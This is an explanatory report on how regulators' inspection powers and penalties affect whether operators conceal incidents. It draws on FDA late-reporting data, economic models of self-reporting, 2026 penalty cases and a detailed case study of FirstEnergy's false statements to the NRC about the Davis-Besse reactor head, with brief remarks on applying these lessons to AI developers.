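# Regulator access and penalties as safeguards against concealed incidents

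## Why regulators depend on operators' reports, and when hiding an incident pays

A safety regulator is a public body that sets rules for a hazardous activity, checks whether companies follow them and punishes those that do not. Such bodies oversee nuclear power stations, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, vaccine factories, water companies and makers of driverless cars. The company or institution that runs the regulated activity, known as the operator, must usually report to the regulator when something goes wrong, and regulators learn of most incidents this way. An operator can therefore weaken the regulator's oversight by staying silent, reporting late or disclosing only part of what happened. Economists and lawyers have asked for decades how a regulator's rights of access and its penalties affect that choice. The question arose for artificial intelligence in 2026, when AI developers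 disclosed several incidents of their own.

Operators learn of incidents first because their staff read the gauges, their contractors inspect the equipment, and they hold the measurements. When an 18-inch oil pipeline off Louisiana failed in November 2023, the earliest signs were a pressure change and a mismatch in oil flow on the operator's own instruments, according to the trade magazine Offshore (2026). Operators also collect more data than any inspectorate could gather for itself. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) cites an estimate by Occidental Petroleum that it had to monitor 140,000 points for escaping emissions at just four Texas facilities, which produced between 4 and 7 million pieces of data.

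The same article describes the case of the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado. During a costly review of its brewery, Coors discovered that beer spilled in manufacturing gave off harmful and illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed the finding, and the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the company's review.

### Three ways a report can fail

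A late report is one that the operator makes after the legal deadline or, if there is none, well after it knew of the incident. A misleading statement is a false statement, or a true one that leaves out what the regulator needs to understand the event. A stock error is a mismatch between an operator's records and the actual quantity, identity or condition of the hazardous or critical material it stores. For example, a freezer log may list forty vials of a virus when the freezer holds thirty-eight, or a drum may have the wrong chemical on its label. Stock errors are hard to catch in any system that relies on reports, because there may be no event to trigger a report and the mismatch persists until somebody checks the stock.

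A report can mislead by omission. *Quality analysis of manufacturer's incident reports regarding medical devices* rated 16% of manufacturers' final reports "unqualified", the lowest of its five grades. Manufacturers completed most of the critical fields in most reports, but they answered the question of whether they knew of similar incidents with a similar root cause in only about 56% of cases. A blank answer doesn't prove bad faith, but it deprives the regulator of information that could show the incident is part of a pattern.

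None of these failures shows by itself what the operator knew or intended. Sometimes the operator doesn't know there is anything to report, because nobody detected the leak or nobody realised that the rules covered it. A larger penalty for hiding incidents doesn't help then, so the remedy has to be a duty to test, better instruments or clearer guidance. In other cases somebody in the organisation knows, but the information is passed on slowly. A technician sees an odd reading, a supervisor wonders whether the sensor is faulty, and the person who files reports hears about it a week later. This can happen without any plan to deceive. On the Louisiana pipeline, a controller and a supervisor doubted their data and decided against a shutdown, and the line ran for nearly 13 hours after the first hint of trouble. Slow escalation calls for rules about who must tell whom, a deadline that starts when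 any employee learns of the event, and permission to file a preliminary report before the facts are certain.

Concealment means knowingly withholding, delaying or distorting information that a regulator is owed or has asked for. Of these causes, a penalty for hiding information directly addresses only concealment. However, the causes are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A company can deliberately avoid learning about an incident, or keep a slow procedure because the delay suits it.

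### How common lateness is

Medical device reports provide one of the better measurements of late reporting because most include both the date the manufacturer learned of the event and the date the regulator received the report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and within five working days for certain high-risk events. The reports go into a database called MAUDE, and more than 95% of them come from manufacturers (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

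*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined the 4,432,548 initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022. According to the journal's summary, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% arrived within 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after 180 days. The remaining 685,094 reports had missing or invalid dates.

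The summary's figure of over 1.2 million reports outside the deadline includes that undated group, some of which may have been on time. About 600,500 reports were demonstrably late, which is 13.5% of the total, or 16% of those with usable dates. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. They covered 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

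Three firms, or one manufacturer in a thousand, filed more than half of all late reports. Becton Dickinson filed 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%. These shares don't show how often each firm reported late, because a company that files more reports will tend to file more late ones. Even so, a regulator that wanted to reduce the total would know which firms to inspect.

The dates don't show why the reports were late, and Everhart and colleagues do not claim that they do. Manufacturers might have knowingly withheld information, or they might have needed time to verify events. A Becton Dickinson spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that after an inspection in March 2020 the company reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 and reported what it found. The spokesperson said these were not customer complaints that the company had held back. If that account is right,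 about a quarter of the late reports in the study reached the FDA because an inspection led a company to search its own files. Those reports would then be evidence that the company had not known what its records contained, and that the inspection worked.

Other patterns are harder to explain innocently. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports. On-time reports about it had arrived steadily through the study period, but all the late ones came in the month its maker issued a recall. A company might reclassify old complaints all at once because it had only just recognised a defect, or because it had held them back until it had no choice. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021, and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that it had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before it notified the FDA.

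Like any study of its kind, the study covers only reports that eventually arrived, and it relies on dates that the manufacturers themselves supplied. It misses events that manufacturers never reported, so the share of reportable events that the FDA heard about late or not at all is at least 13.5%.

### Access powers and sanctions

A regulator that does not want to rely on operators' goodwill has two sorts of tool. Access powers are its legal rights to find things out for itself:

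- to enter premises, including by unannounced inspection, of which the operator has no advance notice;
- to obtain records, such as logs, emails and consultants' reports;
- to take samples and run tests, including a back-check, which is an independent repeat of a measurement or audit to test whether the first was honest;
- to interview staff;
- to station a resident inspector, a regulator's own employee, permanently at the site.

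Sanctions are what it can do with the results:

- warn the operator, or publish its name;
- fine it for the incident or the violation;
- add a concealment penalty, an extra sanction for hiding the incident;
- seize products, halt operations or withdraw a licence;
- refer the case to prosecutors, who may bring charges or suspend them under a deferred prosecution agreement while the company pays and meets set conditions.

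Many regulators reduce penalties for operators that report promptly. Everhart and colleagues recommended that the FDA respond to late device reports with the enforcement authority it already has, beginning with warning letters. They also recommended that the FDA or an outside body publish the names of the manufacturers with the most late reports. Finally, they proposed drawing safety data directly from insurance claims and health records, so that the FDA would depend less on what manufacturers choose to report.

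### When hiding pays

Suppose an operator has discovered an incident that the regulator does not know about. Reporting it costs an amount *r*. This includes any fine for the incident itself and also the repairs, lost production, lawsuits and lost custom that follow disclosure. If the operator hides the incident, the regulator finds out anyway with a detection probability *p*, and the operator then pays *r* plus a concealment penalty *c*. With probability 1 − *p* it pays nothing. The expected cost of hiding is therefore *p*(*r* + *c*), and hiding pays when

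*p*(*r* + *c*) < *r*.

Multiplying out gives *pr* + *pc* < *r*, and so *pc* < *r*(1 − *p*). For reporting to be the cheaper course, the concealment penalty must satisfy

*c* > *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If an incident costs $2 million to report and the regulator has a one in ten chance of discovering it independently, the concealment penalty *c* must exceed $2 million × 0.9/0.1, or $18 million, to make hiding cost more on average than reporting. If the chance is one in two, *c* need only exceed $2 million. Without a concealment penalty, the expected cost of hiding is $200,000 in the first case and $1 million in the second, both less than the cost of reporting.

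| Detection probability *p* | Concealment penalty needed, if *r* = $2 million | Total cost to an operator caught hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | above $98 million | above $100 million |
| 0.1 | above $18 million | above $20 million |
| 0.25 | above $6 million | above $8 million |
| 0.5 | above $2 million | above $4 million |
| 0.9 | above $0.22 million | above $2.22 million |

The required penalty falls steeply when detection improves from a low base. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.25 cuts the penalty by $12 million, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts it by less than $2 million. Access powers affect *p* and sanctions mostly affect *c*, so a regulator can partly substitute one for the other. But a regulator that almost never discovers anything for itself needs penalties so large that few legislatures would authorise them and few operators could pay them.

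The required penalty also rises in proportion to *r*. An incident that leads to a $200 million recall needs a concealment penalty above $1.8 billion when *p* is 0.1. If the law caps the concealment penalty at *C*, reporting is cheaper only when *p* exceeds *r*/(*r* + *C*), so a fixed cap deters concealment least when reporting would cost the operator most. With a cap of $1 million, the operator facing a $2 million cost will report if it expects detection with a probability above two-thirds, while the operator facing a $200 million cost will report only if it expects a probability above 99.5%.

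Some of the most serious incidents, such as explosions, are impossible to hide from the neighbours, so the chance of discovery, *p*, is close to one whatever the regulator does. The problem is incidents that are expensive to admit and invisible from outside, such as a thinning tank wall or contamination in a sealed store.

The inequality treats the operator as a single person who cares only about expected cost, but the decision may rest with a manager who will have changed jobs before the regulator finds anything. The relevant *p* is the operator's own estimate, which may be far from the truth. An unreported hazard may also grow, so that the eventual cost exceeds the original *r*, which gives a far-sighted operator another reason to report. These points change the numbers more than the overall argument.

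### What self-reporting saves the regulator

The inequality is a version of a condition in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994). In the paper's model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines a fraction *p* of them. Someone who admits the act pays *r*. Someone who stays silent pays a larger sanction *s* if an examination exposes the act. A violator reports when *r* is no greater than *ps*, and substituting *s* = *r* + *c* gives the inequality above.

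Their main result is that adding self-reporting can improve any enforcement scheme that lacks it. For example, if a regulator examines one firm in ten and fines violators $20 million, each violator expects to pay $2 million on average. If the regulator also lets every violator come forward and pay $2 million for certain, a violation costs a firm the same on average, so firms commit as many violations as before. But violators have no reason to stay silent, and the regulator saves money because it no longer has to examine those who have confessed. If firms dislike risk, they also benefit from replacing a gamble with a certain payment.

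The saving depends on the regulator continuing to examine firms that report nothing. If it stopped, *p* would fall to zero and firms would have no reason to confess. Kaplow and Shavell also point out that the gain shrinks or disappears when reports are expensive to process, or when enforcement means posting officers to watch a whole population, as with traffic police, because a few confessions would not reduce the number of officers needed.

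A version of the model with many acts of differing severity also covers misleading statements, since an operator can report a less serious incident than the one that occurred. To deter this, the expected sanction for the lie must be at least as large as the amount the operator saves by it. Suppose the true incident would cost $10 million to report, a milder version would cost $1 million, and an operator caught lying pays $30 million in total. An operator that reports the milder version saves $9 million but risks paying a further $29 million, so the regulator must examine at least 31% of those that report minor incidents. That is nearly as high as the 33% of non-reporting operators it must examine to deter complete silence about the same incident. If the regulator treats a report of a minor incident as a sign of good faith and looks no further, reporting a milder version becomes the least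 expensive way for an operator to lie.

In the model, everyone tells the truth once the regulator has set *p*, *r* and *s* correctly. In practice many do not, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons. First, the reduction for coming forward may be too small given the odds of detection. They judged that the reductions offered in practice were often modest, even where the chance of punishment was well below one. Second, people may underestimate the odds of detection or the sanction, or may not know that they have broken a rule. For example, a firm might not know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Third, some violators know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely.

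### The incentive not to look

All of this assumes that the operator already knows what happened. Often it has to spend money to find out, and the prospect of liability can discourage it from doing so. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, raised this problem for vicarious liability, which holds a company responsible for its employees' crimes. A company that monitors its employees closely will find more crimes, and the evidence it gathers may help convict it. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) extended the analysis when American lawmakers were already replacing strict vicarious liability with rules that reduced a firm's liability if it acted to deter wrongdoing.

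Pfaff and Sanchirico analyze the equivalent problem for pollution. They start from the premise that a firm that investigates itself becomes easier to catch, because an audit leaves a paper trail and may prompt an employee to talk. In one of their examples, the regulator detects a given harm with probability 30% if the firm has investigated and 15% if it has not. To illustrate the consequence with dollar figures chosen here, suppose the harm is $3 million. To make a firm that has investigated fix every problem worth fixing, the regulator sets the fine at $10 million, so that the expected fine for leaving the harm in place is 30% of that, or $3 million. A firm that has not investigated faces the same fine at half the probability, so it expects to pay $1.5 million.

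Now suppose that an audit would cost $200,000 and the repair $2 million. Society would gain, since spending $2.2 million would remove $3 million of harm. But the firm would lose, since staying ignorant has an expected cost of only $1.5 million. If the repair would instead cost $4 million, more than the harm itself, the audit would merely double the firm's expected fine, from $1.5 million to $3 million. Coors was in roughly this position.

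A concealment penalty on its own does not help, and it may make matters worse by discouraging operators from investigating. The operator in the earlier example has a $2 million incident and a 10% detection probability, so a concealment penalty above $18 million will persuade it to report an incident that it knows about. But an operator that never investigated cannot be guilty of knowingly withholding anything. If the regulator finds the problem, the operator pays *r* without *c*, so its expected cost is $200,000, which is less than the cost of reporting a known incident or the expected cost of hiding one.

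Pfaff and Sanchirico propose larger fines for firms that did not investigate. In the example above, the fine would be $10 million for a firm that had investigated and $20 million for one that had not. Both would then expect to pay $3 million for an unrepaired harm, and the firm with the $2 million repair would find it worthwhile to audit and make the repair. Regulators can seldom observe how hard a firm has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three indirect signs of its effort.

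A regulator can base the fine on how it discovered the violation. If audits tend to leave revealing documents, finding one is some evidence that the firm investigated, and the regulator can charge less. In the article's example, 70% of the caught firms that investigated are caught with a revealing document, against 20% of those that did not investigate. The fines that balance the two cases are one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times the harm without one. (The article's prose gives the lower fine as "one-third of the harm", but the sums work only with one and a third.) An incriminating memo therefore lowers the fine, which is the reverse of what most prosecutors would expect.

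The fine can also depend on disclosure. A firm that reports a harm pays a fine equal to the harm. If the regulator finds a harm that the firm didn't disclose, the firm pays the same, much higher fine whether or not it knew of the harm. The regulator then doesn't have to prove what the firm knew. But this approach depends on truthful reports, and Pfaff and Sanchirico expect firms to disclose their milder violations, hoping to draw attention away from the serious ones. They add that a regulator must pay to keep its detection capacity ready even if every firm reports, much as a country pays for an army in peacetime.

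Their last proposal, inverse negligence, adds a fine for any harm that the firm would have fixed had it known. Criminal law usually punishes a firm more severely if it knew of a harm and left it alone, whereas inverse negligence punishes the firm for not knowing. A legislature could use both approaches, penalising operators that hide what they know and operators that neglect tests they should have run. A law that penalised only concealment would reward operators for not running the tests.

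### Counting and capping penalties

In the models, the regulator sets the sanction as a single number. Actual sanctions depend on rules about what counts as one violation and how much the regulator may charge for each. Two American cases from 2026 show how much these rules affect the penalty. In both, the regulator acted mainly on failures of safety management, and neither penalty was for concealment.

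On 26 May 2026 a tank of white liquor, a caustic solution used in pulping wood, ruptured at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers and injuring 12. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, in *Nippon Dynawave faces $10 million in state penalties* (2026), found that the company had received three reports between August 2025 and February 2026 showing that corrosion had thinned the tank's walls well below the safe minimum. The industry standard gave the company the choice of repairing the tank, lowering the liquid level or taking the tank out of use. Its staff discussed these options, according to emails and internal documents, but the company took none of them. The department used its access powers to reach these findings, interviewing more than 70 witnesses, reviewing more than 40,000 documents and examining the mill's other tanks over six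 months.

State rules let the department class a violation as "egregious" and cite each instance separately. It issued one such citation for each of the 43 weeks in which the company kept the tank in service unchanged after the initial report. With 32 other citations for failures in emergency response and in tank inspection and upkeep, the penalty came to $9,177,127, the largest in the department's history. The previous record was $2.9 million. The average is about $122,000 per citation, though the citations differ in gravity. Weekly citations make the penalty grow for as long as the operator does nothing, which a single citation for operating an unsafe tank would not do. Nippon Dynawave disputes that its conduct was egregious and willful and says it will appeal, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Longview, WA paper mill slapped with record $10M fine in fatal spill* (2026). It also says the root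 cause of the failure is still under investigation.

The state's Department of Ecology worked under a tighter limit. Washington law caps its penalties for environmental violations at $10,000 per incident per day. The department identified 34 violations, some lasting as long as eight days, and imposed a penalty of $296,500, plus $665,000 to recover emergency response costs. Even if all 34 had lasted eight days and drawn the maximum penalty, the total would have been $2.72 million. If a legislature capped a concealment penalty in the same way, an operator would have to hide a single incident for 200 days before the penalty could reach the $2 million needed at a detection probability of one half. At a probability of one in ten, it would take 1,800 days, or nearly five years.

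A pipeline off Louisiana failed in 2023 and leaked 1.1 million gallons of oil. In January 2026 the federal pipeline safety regulator issued a $9.6 million penalty against Panther Operating Company, which runs the line for Third Coast Infrastructure. The penalty was the largest in the agency's history and about as much as the agency normally collects in fines from the whole industry in a year ($8 million to $10 million), according to The Independent's *Record $9.6 million fine for Third Coast after substantial oil spill*. The regulator alleged that the company lacked proper emergency procedures and had not adequately assessed the risks to the pipeline. A Third Coast spokesperson called aspects of the allegations inaccurate and said the company would take them up with the agency.

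Bill Caram, who directs the Pipeline Safety Trust, a safety group, welcomed the record but put the proposed fine at less than 3% of the company's estimated annual earnings, which implies earnings of more than $320 million. The percentage indicates that the company can afford the fine, but whether the fine deters depends on how it compares with what the company saved by not complying. Caram made the same comparison: "True deterrence requires penalties that make noncompliance more expensive than compliance." Neither *The Independent* nor *Offshore* gives a figure for that saving.

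The size of the fine allows a rough calculation. Suppose an operator expected to pay $9.6 million in total if the regulator caught it hiding an incident, and put the chance of being caught at one half. Its expected penalty would be $4.8 million, so it would report only incidents that cost less than that to disclose. A precautionary shutdown and repairs could plausibly cost more for a company with a stake in some 1,900 miles of pipeline.

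## Davis-Besse: misleading answers at an inspected nuclear plant

Stationing a resident inspector at a site should raise the chance of discovering what an operator hides more than any other access power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Two worked at Davis-Besse, a plant on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, while acid was eating into the steel lid of its reactor. In autumn 2001 the plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection of that lid. The company's written case for the delay included false statements.

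### The lid and the bulletin

The lid, or reactor vessel head, is an 80-ton cap of carbon steel about six inches thick. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles pass through it, and the control rods that regulate the nuclear reaction move up and down inside them. The water in the vessel contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons but can also corrode carbon steel. A nozzle that cracks all the way around can shoot out of the head and leave a hole that lets coolant escape. If the backup systems then fail, the core may melt.

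Leaking coolant usually leaves a crust of boric acid on the outside of the reactor vessel head. Inspectors at Davis-Besse had to look for it by pushing a camera through small openings at the base of a structure that surrounded the nozzles. The head has to be clean for an inspection to be useful, because old crust makes a new leak hard to see.

Early in 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles. That August the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01 to the operators of all reactors of the same general type. The NRC Inspector General's *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) describes what followed. Twelve reactors had cracked nozzles or seemed highly likely to develop them. The NRC asked their operators either to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or to explain why the plants would still meet safety requirements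 without an inspection. By 1 November the operators of ten of the twelve had inspected or agreed to shut down in time, and the NRC soon gave an eleventh a 19-day extension, which left only Davis-Besse.

FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, due at the end of March 2002. It expected that shutdown to last 34 days, whereas one starting in January would take 45 days and cost more, mainly because replacement electricity would be more expensive.

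### What FirstEnergy wrote and what its engineers knew

Between September and November 2001, FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters defending the later date. In a statement of facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), the company admitted that four of them contained false statements.

| Subject | FirstEnergy's statement | What its engineers knew |
|---|---|---|
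| Procedure | Staff inspected the head under the plant's boric acid corrosion programme. | The engineer who inspected it in 1996 had noted that staff could not fully carry out the programme's steps. The same engineer approved this letter. |
| 1996 inspection | Staff inspected the entire head. | The openings were too small and badly placed for that, as a videotape of the inspection showed. The engineer who made the tape and another who reviewed it in 2001 both approved the letter. |
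| 2000 cleaning | Staff cleaned the head so that they could inspect bare metal in 2002. | The engineer who inspected the head in 2000 knew that substantial deposits remained. A consultant's letter of September 2001 also described them. |
| Nozzles seen in 1996 | Staff inspected every nozzle except four in the centre. | The videotape contradicted this too, but the 1996 inspector assured a colleague who was calculating the plant's accident risk that it was correct. |

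Plant staff knew that nobody had properly inspected the reactor vessel head, and the letters hid this from the NRC. The admitted facts do not include knowledge of a hole in the head. Staff had attributed the deposits to leaking flanges above it, and some may have believed that the reactor was safe.

The completeness of the 1996 inspection mattered to the risk calculation. To estimate how far a crack might have grown, an analyst needs a date on which the nozzle was still sound. A complete inspection in 1996 would have supplied that date for nearly every nozzle. With only a partial inspection, a crack on an unseen nozzle could have been growing for longer. The risk assessment in FirstEnergy's last letter relied partly on the 1996 inspection, and NRC staff debated how much credit to give the plant for past inspections.

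The deposits also mattered because the plant's licence conditions allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the head and the nozzles, and required a shutdown within 36 hours if anyone found a leak. An honest account of thick deposits in places the camera could not reach would have given the NRC reason to ask whether the plant was already leaking.

### From a shutdown order to a compromise

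The NRC's staff found FirstEnergy's photographs of the reactor head too poor to justify a delay. Davis-Besse was one of seven reactors built to the same manufacturer's design, and cracks had been found in all of the other six. In November the staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December. The agency's lawyers had no objection, and on 21 November the draft went to the five commissioners who lead the NRC.

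Around 27 November a senior NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the draft and asked what the company could offer instead. By that afternoon it had sent a list. The company offered to shut down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and take several steps to help operators respond to an accident.

Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met the next day and voted twice. In the first vote, three voted to go ahead with the order. The official who had called the meeting then asked the narrower question of whether anyone expected a nozzle ejection or another serious event before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely. The NRC dropped the order the following day. Its staff kept no minutes of the meeting, and the agency did not explain its reasons to FirstEnergy in writing until December 2002.

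The shutdown began on 16 February as agreed. Five nozzles had cracked, according to the Inspector General. During repairs in March, workers discovered a cavity about five inches long, four to five inches wide and six inches deep beside one of them. Acid had dissolved the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining, no more than three-eighths of an inch thick, to hold back water at roughly 2,000 pounds per square inch.

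*Nuclear Regulation* (2004) is a review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It reports the NRC's preliminary estimate that, given the head's condition on 16 February, the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed. The NRC warned that this estimate was very uncertain. FirstEnergy had originally planned to run the plant until 30 March, about two and a half weeks before the lower end of that range.

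### The dispute over the NRC's decision

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The law lets the NRC act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe, but many staff told investigators they were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation. Some also worried about a legal challenge, although FirstEnergy's president had said the plant would shut down voluntarily if the NRC's technical staff remained unconvinced. He told investigators that a telephone call would have been enough to bring about the shutdown.

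The NRC's chairman rejected most of this. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, pointed out that the bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later date and that the staff had agreed unanimously on safety before they accepted a later date. The inspection also confirmed their predictions about the cracks, which posed no immediate danger. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by the cavity, which the staff did not know about. He agreed only that they should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's offer.

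Meserve was right about the cracks, and the staff's forecast was good for the question they had asked. But he also defended the decision by pointing out that the Inspector General had not challenged the staff's assessment of FirstEnergy's information. The Inspector General had deliberately left the adequacy of that information to a separate investigation, so the lack of a challenge did not mean that it agreed with the staff. The staff could have reached a unanimous judgement in good faith and still relied partly on a false record.

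Truthful letters might not have changed the outcome much. The NRC's task force thought that, with accurate information in autumn 2001, the agency "may have" identified the leaks and the damage "a few months sooner", according to the NRC's (2004) reply to GAO. By then the corrosion had been under way for years. The NRC had a bigger opportunity to find it during the refuelling shutdown of spring 2000, when its inspectors were on site and photographs of the head existed.

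### What the inspectors could see

The NRC had ample legal access. Under its rules, resident inspectors get the same immediate access as plant employees, and staff may not announce an inspector's arrival. Operators must telephone the NRC within one, four or eight hours of specified events, depending on severity, and generally send a written report within 60 days. Serious damage to a main safety barrier must be reported within eight hours. But these deadlines are of little use until someone recognises that a reportable event has occurred.

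Section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations also applies when no event has triggered a report. It requires the information an operator gives the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", which prohibits misleading omissions as well as lies. An operator that identifies information with significant implications for public safety must also notify the NRC within two working days, even if no other rule requires a report.

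GAO found that the inspectors had seen several signs of trouble:

- Until mid-1998 the cooling system lost about 0.06 gallons a minute or less from unidentified sources. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons. Workers repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the plant continued to lose between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute.
- Before 1998 the air coolers in the reactor building had seldom needed cleaning. Workers cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
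- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. Boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002.
- The filters also collected dark particles of iron oxide, a sign that steel was corroding somewhere.

None of these signs exceeded a limit that would have forced the NRC to act. The limit for unidentified leakage was 1 gallon a minute, several times the actual rate after the repair. The earlier increase also had an innocent explanation in the faulty valve. FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers a routine job, and the inspectors came to treat it as one.

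The photographs from 2000 show rust-coloured boric acid on the head. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the two resident inspectors a report containing them. The inspector did not remember this but had no reason to doubt it, and he told GAO that he would not have thought the condition significant at the time. The other inspector said he might well have read the report and assumed the company would clean the head before restarting the reactor. The company did not finish cleaning it, although its work orders and later reports indicated that it had. An inspector who relied on those records would have believed the same false account that FirstEnergy gave headquarters a year later, and only a back-check with a camera on the head itself would have exposed it.

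The inspectors' training and workload made such a check less likely. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 shutdown did not know of the NRC's notices about boric acid corrosion. The senior engineering post responsible for Davis-Besse was vacant from September 1999 to May 2000, a period that included the shutdown. The plant's staff wrote several hundred problem reports a month, and the NRC gave less attention to operators it considered good performers, such as FirstEnergy. Under an assessment system it introduced in April 2000, the NRC gave Davis-Besse only green ratings, the best available, until the cavity was discovered.

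The Inspector General separately examined the NRC's conduct during the 2000 shutdown. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, Collins (2004) accepted on behalf of the staff that the agency's programmes needed improvement. Bell (2004) replied in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* and wrote of an "institutional failure" on the NRC's part.

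### Penalties for the company and the engineers

In April 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the largest civil penalty in the agency's history. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million under the deferred prosecution agreement, including $4.35 million for community projects such as a wildlife refuge. It accepted that prosecutors could prove that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. The Justice Department agreed to drop the matter if the company cooperated and obeyed federal criminal law until the end of that year. The company could not pass either sum on to electricity customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

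The two penalties totaled $33.45 million, well above the estimated cost of the extra days of shutdown. During its 2000 shutdown, the company spent $23 million on replacement power over 42 days, or about $550,000 a day. At that rate, the 11 extra days of a January shutdown would have cost about $6 million, although winter prices would have raised the figure. Under the incentive inequality set out earlier, a company that expected to pay $33.45 million for misleading the NRC would gain from it only if it thought the chance of discovery was below about 15%.

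FirstEnergy had little reason in 2001 to expect such a penalty. In fiscal year 2003 the NRC proposed fines totalling $120,000 against two operators for incomplete or inaccurate information, an average of $60,000 each. With a $60,000 penalty and $6 million at stake, the company would expect to gain from misleading the regulator unless it put the chance of discovery at about 99% or higher.

The inspection in spring 2002 was going to expose the state of the head, so false statements could delay discovery by only a few months. They were therefore unlikely to be a calculated gamble on never being caught. The engineers may have expected the inspection to find little wrong, in which case nobody would have had a reason to reread their letters. The repairs and the two-year closure cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, 19 times the combined penalties.

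Prosecutors also charged two former employees and a contractor with making false statements. In October 2007 a jury in Toledo convicted David Geisen, a former manager, and acquitted Rodney Cook, the contractor. A judge sentenced Geisen to four months of home confinement, three years of probation and 200 hours of community service, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). The judge also fined him $7,500. In a separate 2008 trial, a jury convicted Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of the reactor coolant systems, on three counts, and he received probation. Prasoon Goyal, a design engineer, avoided trial through his own deferred prosecution agreement, according to the Corporate Crime Reporter's *Since When Do Nuclear Companies Get Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (2006).

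Gibbons's opinion in *United States v. Geisen* (2010) upheld Geisen's conviction on appeal, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. The mixed verdicts reflect how hard these cases are to prove, because several people draft and approve a company's letter to its regulator, and prosecutors must show what each of them knew. No senior executive faced charges. Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio congressman, called the $28 million penalty "a slap on the wrist" and wanted the company's leaders held to account, according to The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*. The penalty was about 3% of FirstEnergy's annual income of $878 million.

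### Does a permanent presence prevent concealment?

At Davis-Besse, the staff who assessed the letters worked at headquarters in Maryland, and GAO found that the resident inspectors' knowledge of the leaks had not reached specialists who might have understood it. So the NRC held evidence that cast doubt on the letters, but the people deciding whether to believe the letters did not have it. What evaluators placed inside AI companies learn could likewise fail to reach the people who assess those companies' statements.

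There is still a good case for resident inspectors. GAO could list most of the missed warnings because the NRC had people at the plant. According to the NRC, the resident inspectors also discovered in February 2007 that FirstEnergy had commissioned a new study of the corrosion for an insurance dispute. The consultants concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, whereas the company had told the NRC that the damage developed over a much longer period.

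One failure also cannot show how often resident inspectors deter concealment, because there is no case to study when an operator decides against lying. The evidence from Davis-Besse supports the narrower conclusion that inspectors on site raise the chance of detection when they know what a warning sign means, have time to pursue it, and check the operator's written claims against the equipment.

The NRC and GAO disagreed about how much to rely on those written claims. The NRC complained that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the NRC must depend on operators for complete and accurate information. GAO added a description of the rule to its report but warned the NRC against placing "undue reliance" on it.

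After the discovery, the NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor heads, trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and revised its inspection guidance. One of its task force's 51 recommendations was to set "action levels" for unidentified leakage, so that a rising trend would bring closer scrutiny before the plant reached the legal limit. If the NRC had used such a system in 1999, the leakage that remained after the valve repair might have prompted another search. When GAO reviewed the NRC's response in 2004, more than half of the agency's planned actions were still incomplete. The NRC rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions and to develop a way to spot early declines in an operator's safety performance. It said that its existing shutdown guidance was sufficient and that the second proposal would draw it into managing the plants.

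The Reactor Oversight Process, the system that gave Davis-Besse its green ratings, is now under revision. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to revise the oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators. The final rules are due by November 2026. Reducing unnecessary burden was already an NRC goal in 2001, and officials cited it to the Inspector General to explain why they had considered FirstEnergy's costs. If the revision reduces inspectors' hours at plants, the NRC will have fewer chances to check operators' statements independently.

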